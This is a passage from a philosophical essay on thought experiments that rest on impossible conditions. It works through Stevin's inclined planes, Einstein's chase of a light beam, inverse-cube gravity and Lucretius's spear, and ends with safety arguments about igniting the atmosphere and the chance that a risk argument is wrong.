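If answers like these stayed the same however an author told the story, they would refute Williams's charge that the wording produces the verdict, as well as the suspicion that readers fill the gaps at random. They would also help Beck, who needs to know only how we apply our present concept. But a majority falls short of the agreement between observers that Meier asks for, and in these experiments a sizable minority responded to whether the operation failed.

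Stable answers would not show that the operation is possible, or that a cerebrum would carry someone's character into a new body. They would not even show that the background conditions are harmless, since readers might share a false assumption. If most readers assume a soul, for example, they will agree with one another and still be wrong about what happens to the patient. Answers may also be stable because readers are not responding to the factors that the philosophers were varying, which could explain why a majority would report survival even when both mind and body are gone.

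It is also unclear whether there is a single concept to measure. *Folk concepts of person and identity* (2016) argues that people use several, and sometimes call someone the same individual but no longer a person. Tierney and colleagues think that different decisions draw on different concepts. They told some participants that people's core characteristics change a great deal around the end of university, and told others that these hardly change at all. The first group thought they deserved less punishment for cheating in an exam a year earlier, but were no less anxious about a root canal a year away. So a policy on punishment and a policy on future pain might need different evidence, and deciding whether the traveller "survives" the trip to Mars would not settle either policy.

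For some decisions, we can use evidence about real patients. Wagner describes a 2015 study in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases how much the patient had changed. Relatives saw the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral character, and the least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. The relatives reported how patients seemed to them, and patients may experience the change differently. But a committee deciding how much weight to give an advance directive can use these reports without imagining a brain transplant.

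## Physics with impossible apparatus and altered laws

Disputes about transplants and teletransporters are hard to settle partly because nobody can calculate how much an altered detail matters. Physicists routinely reason about frictionless surfaces, and occasionally about worlds with different laws, but they can usually work out from the equations how a false assumption changes the answer.

### Stevin's chain on a double slope

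In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin published a proof about weights on slopes that requires perfectly smooth surfaces. Two bodies rest on opposite sides of a ridge, joined by a cord over the top, and Stevin wanted to know how heavy they must be to balance. In his worked example, in *The Principal Works of Simon Stevin, Mechanics*, both slopes run from the same peak to the same level, but the left is twice as long as the right and therefore gentler.

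Stevin hangs a loop of fourteen equal, evenly spaced balls around the ridge. Four lie on the long slope, two lie on the short slope, and eight hang underneath in a symmetrical curve. If the four balls on the long slope pulled harder than the two on the short one, the loop would start to slide round to the left. But once each ball had moved into the next one's place, the arrangement would be the same as at the start. The imbalance would remain, so the loop would keep moving for ever, which Stevin calls absurd. The same reasoning rules out motion to the right, so the loop must stay at rest. The eight hanging balls pull equally on both sides, so he removes them and concludes that the four balls on the long slope balance the two on the short slope.

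In general, two bodies balance when their weights are in the same ratio as the lengths of their slopes. In modern terms, gravity pulls a body of weight *W* along a slope of angle *θ* with a force of *W* sin *θ*. The sine is the height of the ridge divided by the length of the slope, so doubling the length halves the pull. *Newton's Second Law* (2026) still derives this formula from Stevin's loop, as a step towards defining mass.

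The modern editor of Stevin's works objects that perpetual motion isn't obviously absurd without friction. A frictionless wheel would spin for ever after one push. Van Dyck, in *Causality and the Reduction to Art of Simon Stevin's Mechanics*, answers that Stevin excludes only motion that starts by itself. *Self-oscillation* (2011) similarly distinguishes a device that only keeps its energy from one that can do useful work, such as lifting a weight. A loop of balls that set itself moving would be the second kind. After each lap the balls would be back at their old heights, so gravity would have given the loop no net energy, yet it would be moving faster than before. The ban Stevin needs therefore applies with or without friction.

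According to *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (2013), inventors failed so persistently to build machines driven by gravity alone that early modern scientists began to think the laws of physics forbade such machines. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because every machine had friction, which might have stopped it even if no law forbade it.

Stevin's ratio doesn't depend on the loop. *Teaching physics during the 17th century* (2013) describes how Evangelista Torricelli derived it from the principle that two connected bodies never start moving unless their common centre of gravity descends. Suppose the ridge is 60 centimetres high, with slopes of two metres and one metre, and a two-kilogram body on the long slope is tied to a one-kilogram body on the short one. If the heavier body slid 10 centimetres, it would drop by 3 centimetres and raise the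 lighter one by 6. Because the heavier body weighs twice as much but would fall only half as far as the lighter one rises, the centre of gravity would stay at the same height, so the bodies would not start moving.

Now make the slopes rough. To keep the calculation simple, let the bodies be blocks that slide, with the cord running over a frictionless pulley. The coefficient of friction, *μ*, is the greatest friction force between two surfaces divided by the force pressing them together. Call the angle of the long slope *a* and that of the short slope *b*. The block on the long slope is about to slide down when its weight, divided by the other block's, reaches

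(sin *b* + *μ* cos *b*) / (sin *a* − *μ* cos *a*).

Swapping the plus and minus signs gives the ratio at which the other block is about to drag this one up. Neither block moves when the ratio is between these two values. The results for the ridge in Torricelli's example are as follows.

| Coefficient of friction | Ratio of weights (long slope to short) at which the blocks stay still |
|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 2 |
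| 0.01 | 1.91 to 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 to 61 |

Stevin's ratio lies inside every range, and the range narrows toward it as the slopes get smoother. Friction lets other pairs of weights stay still, but it does not change gravity's pull along either slope. So the claim about gravity's pull does not depend on the impossible smoothness, although the claim that *only* a ratio of 2 will balance does. Stevin's proof also needed the smoothness, because it infers from the loop's stillness that the two sides pull equally, and a rough loop might stay still even if they pulled unequally.

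The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a Galilean idealisation, which ignores a physical influence such as friction to study the underlying behaviour. Unlike ignoring a falling stone's colour, ignoring friction changes the result, so anyone who uses that result has to decide whether to add friction back.

Stevin discusses this in his companion book on practice. In one example, a man turns a wheel whose radius is six times that of its axle, and a 600-pound load hangs from the axle. A pull of 100 pounds balances the load, but he must pull a little harder to raise it because the axle rubs. As Van Dyck points out, the theory gives the minimum force, so a builder knows that no amount of grease will let the man raise the load with 90 pounds. But the theory also implies that the slightest force would move a wagon on a level road. Stevin says the force people really need there is entirely due to obstacles,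 such as air and the rubbing of axles and wheels, so someone deciding how many horses to buy would learn almost nothing from the theory.

Stevin also made an even safer idealisation by treating all plumb lines as parallel, though they converge towards the centre of the Earth. He noted that the beam of a balance would have to be many miles long before anyone could detect the difference.

### Chasing a beam of light

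Parfit's example of a useful impossibility was Einstein's ride beside a beam of light. It is hard to say what the ride proves, and Norton (2010), in *Chasing the Light*, finds that most commentators repeat the story without noticing this difficulty.

Einstein recalled late in life that at sixteen he had imagined pursuing a beam of light at its own speed, *c*. He would then see a light wave with its crests and troughs fixed in place. He gave three reasons for thinking that no such wave exists. Nobody has ever observed one, and Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, do not permit one. The pursuer also ought to find the same laws as someone standing on the ground, which would leave him no way to tell that he was moving.

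Norton shows that a believer in the ether, the argument's obvious target, could have answered all three points. Nineteenth-century physicists thought the ether was the medium that carried light, at speed *c* relative to the ether. We are not moving through the ether at *c*, so we do not see frozen light. Maxwell's equations, as physicists then understood them, do permit frozen light. A light wave has the form sin 2π(*x* − *ct*)/*λ*, where *x* is position, *t* is time and *λ* is the wavelength. The pursuer measures position from himself, as *X* = *x* − *ct*, so for him the wave is sin 2π*X*/*λ*. This expression does not depend on time, so the wave is standing still. He can tell that he is moving because the light has stopped, as a surfer can tell from staying on the same wave.

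The story therefore does not refute the ether. Norton suggests that Einstein later used it against emission theories, in which light leaves its source at *c* relative to the source, much as a bullet leaves a gun. Einstein spent a long time on such theories before 1905. If one of them were true, frozen light could exist without anyone chasing it, because a lamp receding from us at *c* would leave a motionless wave behind it.

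All three reasons now have some force. The universe is full of luminous bodies, so if any had passed near us fast enough, we should have encountered frozen light. A frozen wave is also a static electric and magnetic field, and experimenters had tested Maxwell's account of such fields more thoroughly than any other part of his theory. That account rules out motionless waves in empty space.

The third reason is that, in an emission theory, the present state of a light wave would not determine what happens next. The wave's speed would depend on how its source was moving, but a snapshot would look the same whether the wave was racing past or standing still. Light has intensity, colour and polarisation (the direction in which its fields vibrate), but no other property that indicates its speed. An emission theory therefore could not work like Maxwell's theory, which calculates the next moment from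 the present one.

Norton's reconstruction makes good sense of the argument, but the historical evidence for it is indirect. Einstein did not study Maxwell's theory until about 1898, so the version that mentions the equations must be later than the one he imagined as a schoolboy. He later gave reasons for abandoning emission theories that match the snapshot argument, but he doesn't seem to have said that he got them from the light-beam story. In a shorter account, *Chasing a Beam of Light*, Norton concedes that the story may record only the hunches of a clever sixteen-year-old.

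On either reading, the impossible speed doesn't undermine the thought experiment. Its purpose is to find out what follows if an ether theory or an emission theory is true, and both kinds of theory allow a body to move at *c*. A defender of an emission theory could not dismiss the case by appealing to relativity without giving up the theory. The objections to emission theories also apply at lower speeds, although frozen light is the easiest case to picture. Under an emission theory, a lamp receding at half the speed of light would send us light at half the usual speed, and a snapshot of this slow wave would look just like one of an ordinary wave.

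The assumption that did cause trouble was an ordinary-looking one, that the pursuer and the person on the ground share the same time. We make it when we write *X* = *x* − *ct*. Einstein said that nobody could resolve the paradox while this belief in absolute time went unnoticed. He replaced it in 1905, and in special relativity anyone travelling below *c* still measures light passing at *c*. An emission theorist accepts absolute time, so we may use it to show what follows from an emission theory. But the story alone does not show that we should give up absolute time.

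### Gravity as an inverse-cube law

Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks what would have happened after the big bang if doubling the distance had cut it to an eighth, as under an inverse cube law, and whether stars would have failed to form. The scenario breaks a law of nature, but the question makes perfect sense and we could learn a great deal from answering it. The Encyclopedia concludes that Wilkes's strict rule is too strong.

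A planet of mass *m* has angular momentum *L*, which for a circular orbit is its mass times its speed times its distance *r* from the Sun. *L* stays constant as long as the force points straight at the Sun, however the force varies with distance. Physicists use the effective potential, *U*, to find out whether an orbit is stable. The planet's distance from the Sun changes like the position of a ball rolling on a landscape of height *U*(*r*). A stable circular orbit corresponds to the bottom of a dip in the landscape, where a nudged ball rolls back.

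With the actual law, the force is *k*/*r*², where *k* measures the strength of the attraction, and the landscape is

*U* = *L*²/2*mr*² − *k*/*r*.

The first term comes from the planet's sideways motion and keeps the planet away from the Sun. This term dominates close to the Sun, while the gravity term dominates far away. Their sum has a minimum at *r* = *L*²/*mk*.

With an inverse-cube force, *k*/*r*³, the landscape becomes

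*U* = *L*²/2*mr*² − *k*/2*r*² = (*L*²/*m* − *k*)/2*r*².

Both terms now vary with distance in the same way, so neither can be larger close in and smaller far out, and there is no dip. *The Inverse Cube Force Law* (Baez, 2025) discusses Newton's related discovery that an extra inverse-cube force can make a body go round faster or slower by a constant factor without changing how its distance varies over time. This works because the outward push due to sideways motion is also an inverse-cube force.

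If *L*²/*m* is greater than *k*, the landscape slopes down away from the Sun, and the planet escapes. If it is less than *k*, the landscape slopes down towards the Sun, and the planet spirals in unless it is moving outwards fast enough to get away. If the two are equal, the landscape is flat, and the planet can circle at any distance, but nothing will bring it back if it drifts. *Motion in nearly circular orbit*, a set of notes from the University of Texas, confirms that circular orbits are unstable under this law.

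Suppose a push gave the Earth a velocity of one metre per second towards the Sun. Under the actual law of gravity, its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, would vary by about 5,000 kilometres either way each year. Under an inverse-cube law that gave it the same circular orbit before the push, it would keep drifting inwards at one metre per second and reach the Sun in about 4,700 years.

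This doesn't settle whether stars would form, because the pressure of hot gas, rather than orbital motion, holds stars up. But a rough calculation suggests a similar difficulty. If we compress a ball of simple gas under ordinary gravity, without letting heat escape, its pressure grows faster than its weight and pushes it back out. Under an inverse-cube law, the two would grow at the same rate, so the ball wouldn't settle at any particular size.

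The reasoning remains sound even though the scenario breaks a physical law, because that law is the factor under study. We changed how gravity depends on distance and kept the planet's mass, the way forces alter motion, and the conservation of angular momentum the same. None of these depends on the inverse-square law, so we knew everything about the altered world that the calculation required. In the story about people who split, by contrast, readers have to guess what else has changed.

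Wilkes's warning that laws are connected still applies to more ambitious questions. One explanation of the inverse-square law is that gravity spreads over the surface of a sphere, whose area grows as the square of its radius. On that view, adding a fourth dimension of space would give an inverse-cube law. The planet's orbit would come out the same, because it lies in a plane. But electrical forces, and therefore atoms, would presumably change too, so we could no longer assume that ordinary planets or gas would exist. How far we can trust the scenario depends on how much other physics the question involves.

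### The spear at the edge of space

Lucretius's story of throwing a spear at the edge of the universe fails to prove that space is infinite, even though it requires no special law or impossible speed. Getting to the edge would be hard, but the throw itself is physically ordinary.

Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, quotes an older version, in which the Greek philosopher Archytas asks whether he could stretch out his hand or a stick at the edge. Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument in disguise, so when one fails, we should be able to find a false premise or a bad step. The premise that something always lies beyond an edge draws on experience. As Norton says, we have never met a boundary of space that we could not pass, unless something already on the far side blocked the way. The false premise is the unstated one that a finite space must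 have an edge. If space curved back on itself as a circle does, a spear that flew far enough could return from behind the thrower. The argument fails because a finite space could have this shape, whether or not ours does.

Checking whether the spear, the thrower and the throw were physically possible would not have exposed the error. Lucretius had little chance of noticing it, since mathematicians did not work out the geometry of curved three-dimensional spaces until the nineteenth century.

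Norton sets Archytas's argument beside one of Aristotle's for the opposite conclusion. In Aristotle's argument, an endless pointer turns about the centre of the universe, and an endless straight line lies off to one side. The pointer starts out parallel to the line and then turns towards it. The angle at which it first crosses the line can't be 20 degrees, because it had already crossed at 10, and it can't be 10, because it had already crossed at 5. There is no first angle, so the pointer never crosses, which is absurd. Aristotle concluded that the universe cannot be infinite.

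Aristotle's argument about an endless rotating pointer fails because he assumed that its crossing of a line must have a first moment. If the line is one metre from the centre, a pointer one degree from parallel crosses it about 57 metres away, and a pointer a hundredth of a degree from parallel crosses it nearly six kilometres away. The pointer crosses at every angle above zero, and there is no smallest angle above zero, so there is no first crossing. The pointer is physically impossible, since its distant parts would have to move faster than light, but the argument would fail even if the pointer could exist.

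### What is left of the strict rule

Wilkes's strict rule bans any conflict with current scientific theory, so it excludes the sound inverse-cube calculation and allows the unsound argument from Lucretius's spear. It would have allowed the light-beam case in 1896, when no accepted theory forbade the pursuer's speed, but it excludes the case today because relativity forbids that speed, even though the case's argument against emission theories is as strong now as it was then.

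Without Wilkes's exception for limiting cases, the rule would also reject Stevin's smooth slopes. The exception is justified here because the range of weight ratios that can balance narrows to Stevin's ratio as friction approaches zero. But each limiting case has to be checked, because the frictionless wagon on a level road is also one, and it doesn't help in deciding how many horses to buy.

We still need the narrower rule that laws other than the one under study should stay in force unless the author says how they change. Stevin's proof ignores friction but depends on the ban on perpetual motion. If a loop of balls could start moving by itself, we could not use even a frictionless ridge to work out how weights balance. Similarly, if we changed the law of gravity and also let a planet's angular momentum vary arbitrarily, we could not predict where the planet would go.

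Even the narrower rule would let the spear through, because Lucretius broke no law of physics. His mistake was about geometry.

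## How to tell whether an impossible condition matters

We have to trace what a doubtful condition contributes to a scenario's conclusion, because counting the physical laws the scenario breaks is a poor way to judge it. Philosophers who study thought experiments have suggested several ways to trace that contribution.

### Answering "what if" questions

On Cooper's account, a thought experimenter starts from a "what if" question, adjusts her picture of the world to fit the answer, and follows the consequences. The situation is possible if the result is a consistent model, and impossible if she runs into a contradiction. She learns about physical possibility if she kept the actual laws of nature throughout, and otherwise only about logical possibility.

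Galileo reasoned this way against Aristotle's view that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If we tie a musket ball to a cannonball and drop them, the musket ball should hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair also weighs more than the cannonball, so it should fall faster, which contradicts the first conclusion.

Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same rate. As Cooper points out, the contradiction alone does not prove this, because it is consistent with red balls falling faster than blue ones. Galileo had already assumed that colour, shape and chemical composition make no difference. This background condition holds in a vacuum but not in air, where opening a parachute slows a fall. An engineer working out how hard a crate of supplies will land therefore can't rely on Galileo's conclusion, even though nothing in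 his scenario is impossible.

Cooper thinks thought experiments can fail in two ways. We may be unable to answer the "what if" question, because we don't know the relevant laws or because the laws we know don't apply in the imagined situation. She thinks the story about people who split like amoebas fails this way. Or we may answer the question but misjudge whether the result is consistent, as Lucretius did. Impossible conditions mostly cause the first kind of failure, because they often set aside knowledge we need to answer the question.

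### What has to be possible

Whether a scenario has to be possible at all depends on the argument. Roy Sorensen's *Thought Experiments* (1992) divides thought experiments into necessity refuters and possibility refuters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a necessity refuter shows that something a theory rules out is possible. Gettier's story about the coins is one, because it describes a justified true belief that isn't knowledge.

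A counterexample has to be possible in the same sense of "possible" that the claim uses. Suppose a building code says that no building can be safe without a second staircase. A bungalow with an outside door in every room refutes that claim. A tower whose residents can fly can be described without contradiction, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the code is about buildings for people who can't fly.

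A possibility refuter derives an absurdity from something a theory allows. *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman* gives the example of polytheism. Suppose there are two gods and that gods, being perfect, have unlimited power. If they had a shoving match, one could move anything and the other could resist any movement, which is a contradiction. It would be silly to object that the match is impossible, since that is what the argument is meant to show. The argument needs only the premise that if two such gods could exist, they could also shove each other. Stevin's chain similarly derives perpetual motion from an assumed imbalance.

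Possibility refuters are useful in government too. If a minister promises that every school will be above the national average, we can suppose the promise has come true and work out that the average would then be higher than itself. That is impossible on any budget, so there is no need to estimate what the policy would cost.

Sören Häggqvist holds that we use a thought experiment in an argument, much as we use the result of a laboratory experiment. According to Stuart, Fehige and Brown, he denies that it is itself an argument, because an experiment can't be valid or invalid. In his model, a theory implies that a certain result would follow if a certain case came about, but we judge that it wouldn't. If the case is possible, the theory is false. The case must be possible because, on the usual logic of such statements, any result would follow from an impossible case. The theory's claim and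 our judgment would then both be trivially true, so our judgment wouldn't refute the theory.

Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, found that the published statements in Sorensen's two schemas and in Häggqvist's are consistent, but that each set becomes inconsistent once we add a further premise. The Encyclopedia reports a more worrying result for Häggqvist, that none of the commonly accepted thought experiments in philosophy satisfies his model. It seems more likely that the model is too demanding to serve as a general standard than that all these thought experiments are weaker than they look.

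### Swapping in something possible

The most direct test is to replace the impossible condition with a possible one and see whether the conclusion still holds. This test follows from Wilkes's relevance rule. The Encyclopedia notes that thought experiments are well suited to it because people can "rethink" them by changing the details.

David Hume imagined everyone in Great Britain waking up with an extra five pounds in his pocket. He concluded that prices would rise, but that lending would not increase and the interest rate would not change. Money does not appear in pockets overnight, but a finance ministry could print it and post it to everyone. Prices should still rise, because people would have more to spend on the same goods, so the impossible condition does not matter here.

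But if the ministry borrows the money, people may expect higher taxes later and save some of what they receive, and the borrowing may itself push up interest rates. Hume's miracle leaves out where the money comes from. A government planning to send out cheques has to consider that, although a historian of economic ideas can ignore it.

Replacing an impossible condition with a possible one has to leave everything else in the scenario unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. Sometimes there is no possible replacement. For example, nobody has found a real case of a mind that continues without its body. We then have to examine the impossible condition in some other way, since the lack of a replacement doesn't prove that the condition is relevant.

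### Relaxing an idealisation

If the impossible condition is an idealisation, we can check whether real cases approach the ideal result as the assumption comes closer to being true of them. Cooper defends idealised thought experiments on these grounds. Scientists often extrapolate from a series of measurements, and a frictionless surface resembles the end point of a series in which friction keeps decreasing. A critic who accepts such extrapolation would find it hard to explain what is wrong with the thought experiment.

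Her example is Galileo's ball, which rolls down one side of a U-shaped track and, without friction, climbs to the same height on the other. If we flatten the far side, the ball never regains its height and rolls on for ever. With friction equal to a fraction *μ* of the ball's weight, a ball that starts one metre up stops after 1/*μ* metres on the flat. If *μ* is 0.01, it travels 100 metres and still has about 95 per cent of its speed after the first ten. If *μ* is 0.001, it travels a kilometre and has 99.5 per cent of its speed after ten metres.

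An ideal ball with no friction keeps its speed over ten metres and never stops. The first claim becomes more accurate for real balls as friction falls, but the second is false for a ball with any friction. We therefore have to test the particular conclusion we want to use.

Sorensen mentions a case that fails the test more dramatically. If we pull a perfectly uniform hair equally at both ends, it has no more reason to break in one place than in another. The principle that everything happens for a reason therefore implies that it will never break, however hard we pull. Sorensen uses this absurd result against the principle. Someone who believed the result still couldn't make a rope unbreakable by making it more uniform, because the result requires perfect uniformity. Any real rope has a weakest point, however slight the flaw, and will break there under a large enough load.

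A scenario can idealise people as well as surfaces. Cooper imagines a torture victim whose fingernails are being pulled out one by one, and who can stop the torture by pressing a button that sets off a nuclear explosion and kills everyone. Cooper admits that she might well press it, but says the question is what an ideally calm, good and rational person would do. That is reasonable if we want to know what the victim ought to do. But a government deciding whether to give anyone such a button needs to know what a terrified person would do, and the answer changes as soon as we relax the idealisation.

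### Asking what else the law governs

Wilkes accepted a scenario in which a person travels at light speed for studying particle physics, but not for studying what bodies can survive. Her reason suggests another test of whether an impossible condition matters, by checking if the law it breaks also governs what we are studying.

The Encyclopedia warns about physical effects of scale, which are easy to overlook when we imagine something larger or smaller than it is. If we enlarge a five-millimetre ant to a metre and a half, its length increases 300 times, its weight 27 million times, and the cross-section of its legs only 90,000 times. Each square millimetre of leg then has to carry 300 times the load, so the ant would almost certainly collapse. This ruins a story meant to show how an army could fight giant ants, but it doesn't affect a story about whether we may take land from another intelligent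 species, because leg strength has no bearing on property rights.

With everyday concepts, there is often no law to check a scenario against. Tamar Gendler, in *Personal Identity and Thought-Experiments* (2002), suggests checking whether the scenario separates features that normally go together. Many of our concepts depend on such features, and she argues that our judgements become unreliable when they are separated. She is arguing against Parfit's conclusion that identity is not what matters in survival. She is willing to grant that we could care about our successors in the splitting case as we now care about ourselves, even though neither would be identical with us. But it does not follow that identity is unimportant in ordinary life, where it may explain our concern.

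Driving licences show the same mistake in a simpler form. If a spell made someone an excellent driver, we could accept a lift from her without checking her licence. The story shows only that a licence is not strictly necessary for safe driving. A transport ministry would be foolish to abolish licences because of it, since without spells we need them to find out who can drive.

### Steps and routes

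We also need to know whether the outcome requires the impossible condition or could come about in another way. Suppose a burglar has to get past a guard, find a key and open a safe, and has a 50 per cent chance at each stage if he gets that far. His chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If the safe is impossible to open, his chance is zero, whatever his chances at the other stages.

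Suppose that a town can flood from the river, the sea or a reservoir, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of flooding it in the next decade. The town escapes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the chance of a flood is 27.1 per cent. If engineers prove that the reservoir can't fail, they rule out one flood scenario, but the chance of a flood is still 19 per cent, which is most of the original risk.

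Both results depend on how well we have described the problem. The burglar's chance falls to zero only if he can't carry off the safe unopened. If the three floods always happen together because one great storm causes them all, the chance was only 10 per cent to begin with, and making the reservoir safe does not reduce it.

There can also be more than one way to complete a single step. Suppose the burglar can get the key by stealing it or by bribing a clerk, and each method has an independent 30 per cent chance of working. He then has a 51 per cent chance of getting the key and a 12.75 per cent chance overall. If the clerk cannot be bribed, his overall chance falls to 7.5 per cent. Showing that one method is impossible therefore does not necessarily show that the step is impossible.

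The same arithmetic applies to arguments that something is safe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses an analysis of whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, could create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. The analysis used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

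### What a scenario of probability zero can contribute

In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An outcome with probability zero adds nothing, however good or bad it would be. But thinking about it may still correct our beliefs about outcomes that could happen.

Suppose a council is considering a £2 million second flood pump. It believes the chance of a flood over the pump's life is 10 per cent with one pump and 2 per cent with two, and a flood would cost £50 million. The second pump should save 8 per cent of £50 million, or £4 million, so it looks worth buying. Then an engineer asks what would happen if the existing pump could never break down. No such pump exists, but she realises that the streets would flood almost as often, because the drain that feeds it is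 too narrow. A second pump would therefore reduce the chance of a flood only to 9 per cent and save £500,000, so the council should look at the drain instead.

The perfect pump never enters the council's sums as something that might happen. It shows the most that any improvement in reliability could achieve.

A scenario can also help people act on what they already know. Stuart, Fehige and Brown describe Gendler's example of someone who fears flying despite knowing that it is safe. Repeatedly imagining a pleasant flight may help that person more than looking at the statistics again.

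All this assumes that the probability is zero. That is a strong claim, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. So when someone says a catastrophe is impossible, we need to ask how sure they are.

### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the best-known case of this kind. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the problem with Arthur Compton, who later recalled deciding that they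 needed more experiments. The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in July 1945 without those measurements.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in 1946 in a secret report, LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. To calculate the gain, they considered two nitrogen nuclei fusing and breaking up into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which releases 17.7 million electronvolts. Where they were unsure, they assumed whatever made a fire more likely to spread. For example, they assumed that every reaction released this much energy and that energetic nuclei fused whenever they touched.

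The air loses energy mainly through electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller defined the safety factor as the ratio of energy loss to energy gain. They found that it falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, but stays above 1 at every temperature.

A margin of 60 per cent is small when the whole atmosphere is at stake, but a bomb could not heat the air to anything near that temperature. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat it to a few million degrees. The reaction would also need a large volume of hot air, because the alpha particles travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy. Heating just the nitrogen nuclei in a ball of air with that radius to 100 billion degrees would take nearly a million times as much energy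 as Trinity released. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, even bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres would also lose energy as electrons passed it to light.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they could not entirely exclude some more complicated form of burning. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

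### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that physicists had completed this calculation before Trinity. Someone deciding whether to go ahead would want to know the probability of ignition, but a calculation gives only the probability of ignition if the calculation is right. Ord and colleagues express the difference in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

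P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate. Lowering that estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk.

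If a report says that the catastrophe is impossible, P(X|A) is zero and only the second half of the formula remains. The table shows the result for Trinity under different assumptions, using the world population at the time of about 2.3 billion. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Chance of ignition if it is unsound | Overall chance of ignition | Expected deaths |
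|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | about 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 230,000 |

Ord and colleagues give some evidence about the first column, citing a study which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also divide A into three parts, because an argument's theory, model or calculations can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was at most 40 million years old because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric.

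One faulty model came from Los Alamos itself, where designers predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a contribution from lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. These physicists were experts who knew how high the stakes were, so their error is better evidence about the reliability of LA-602 than the retraction rate in biomedicine is.

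The second column matters just as much but is much harder to fill in, as Ord and colleagues admit. Many errors would not make ignition more likely. LA-602 was wrong about how readily nitrogen fuses, but its error overstated the danger. Ord and colleagues allow for this by asking whether a theory or model is adequate for its purpose, not whether it is exactly correct. But pessimistic assumptions about known quantities do not protect us against a process that nobody thought of, and the error about lithium in Castle Bravo was of that kind. The formula therefore does not tell us how dangerous Trinity was, but it does show that calculating ignition to be impossible did not settle the matter.

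### Does this license endless worry?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't justify alarm about every action, even though no argument is certain to be sound. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they point out that we know of no way in which it could. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is a good answer for pencils but not for Trinity, where there was a specific mechanism by which the test might ignite the air and no comparable reason to think that cancelling it would.

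Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, since an unsound argument may have overestimated the risk. But if a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true figure can be lower by at most one in a billion, and it could be higher by far more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. At that level, practically any doubt about the reasoning raises the estimate.

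Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments reduce the doubt without ever removing it, in reply to critics who consider the task hopeless because a further argument might be unsound too. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way. The first was that tiny black holes would evaporate. The second was that any that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so those produced by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. The third was that stable, uncharged black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

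This works only if the arguments are independent. The arguments about the atmosphere are only partly independent, because the same people made them and relied on some of the same physics. If the argument from the volume of hot air had a 2 per cent chance of failing whenever the argument from energy loss failed, the chance that both failed would be one in 50,000 rather than one in a million.

*Probing the Improbable* considers the possibility that its own argument is mistaken. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that we should take safety reports at face value, a report's estimate of one in a billion would become about one in ten million, which is a hundred times higher.

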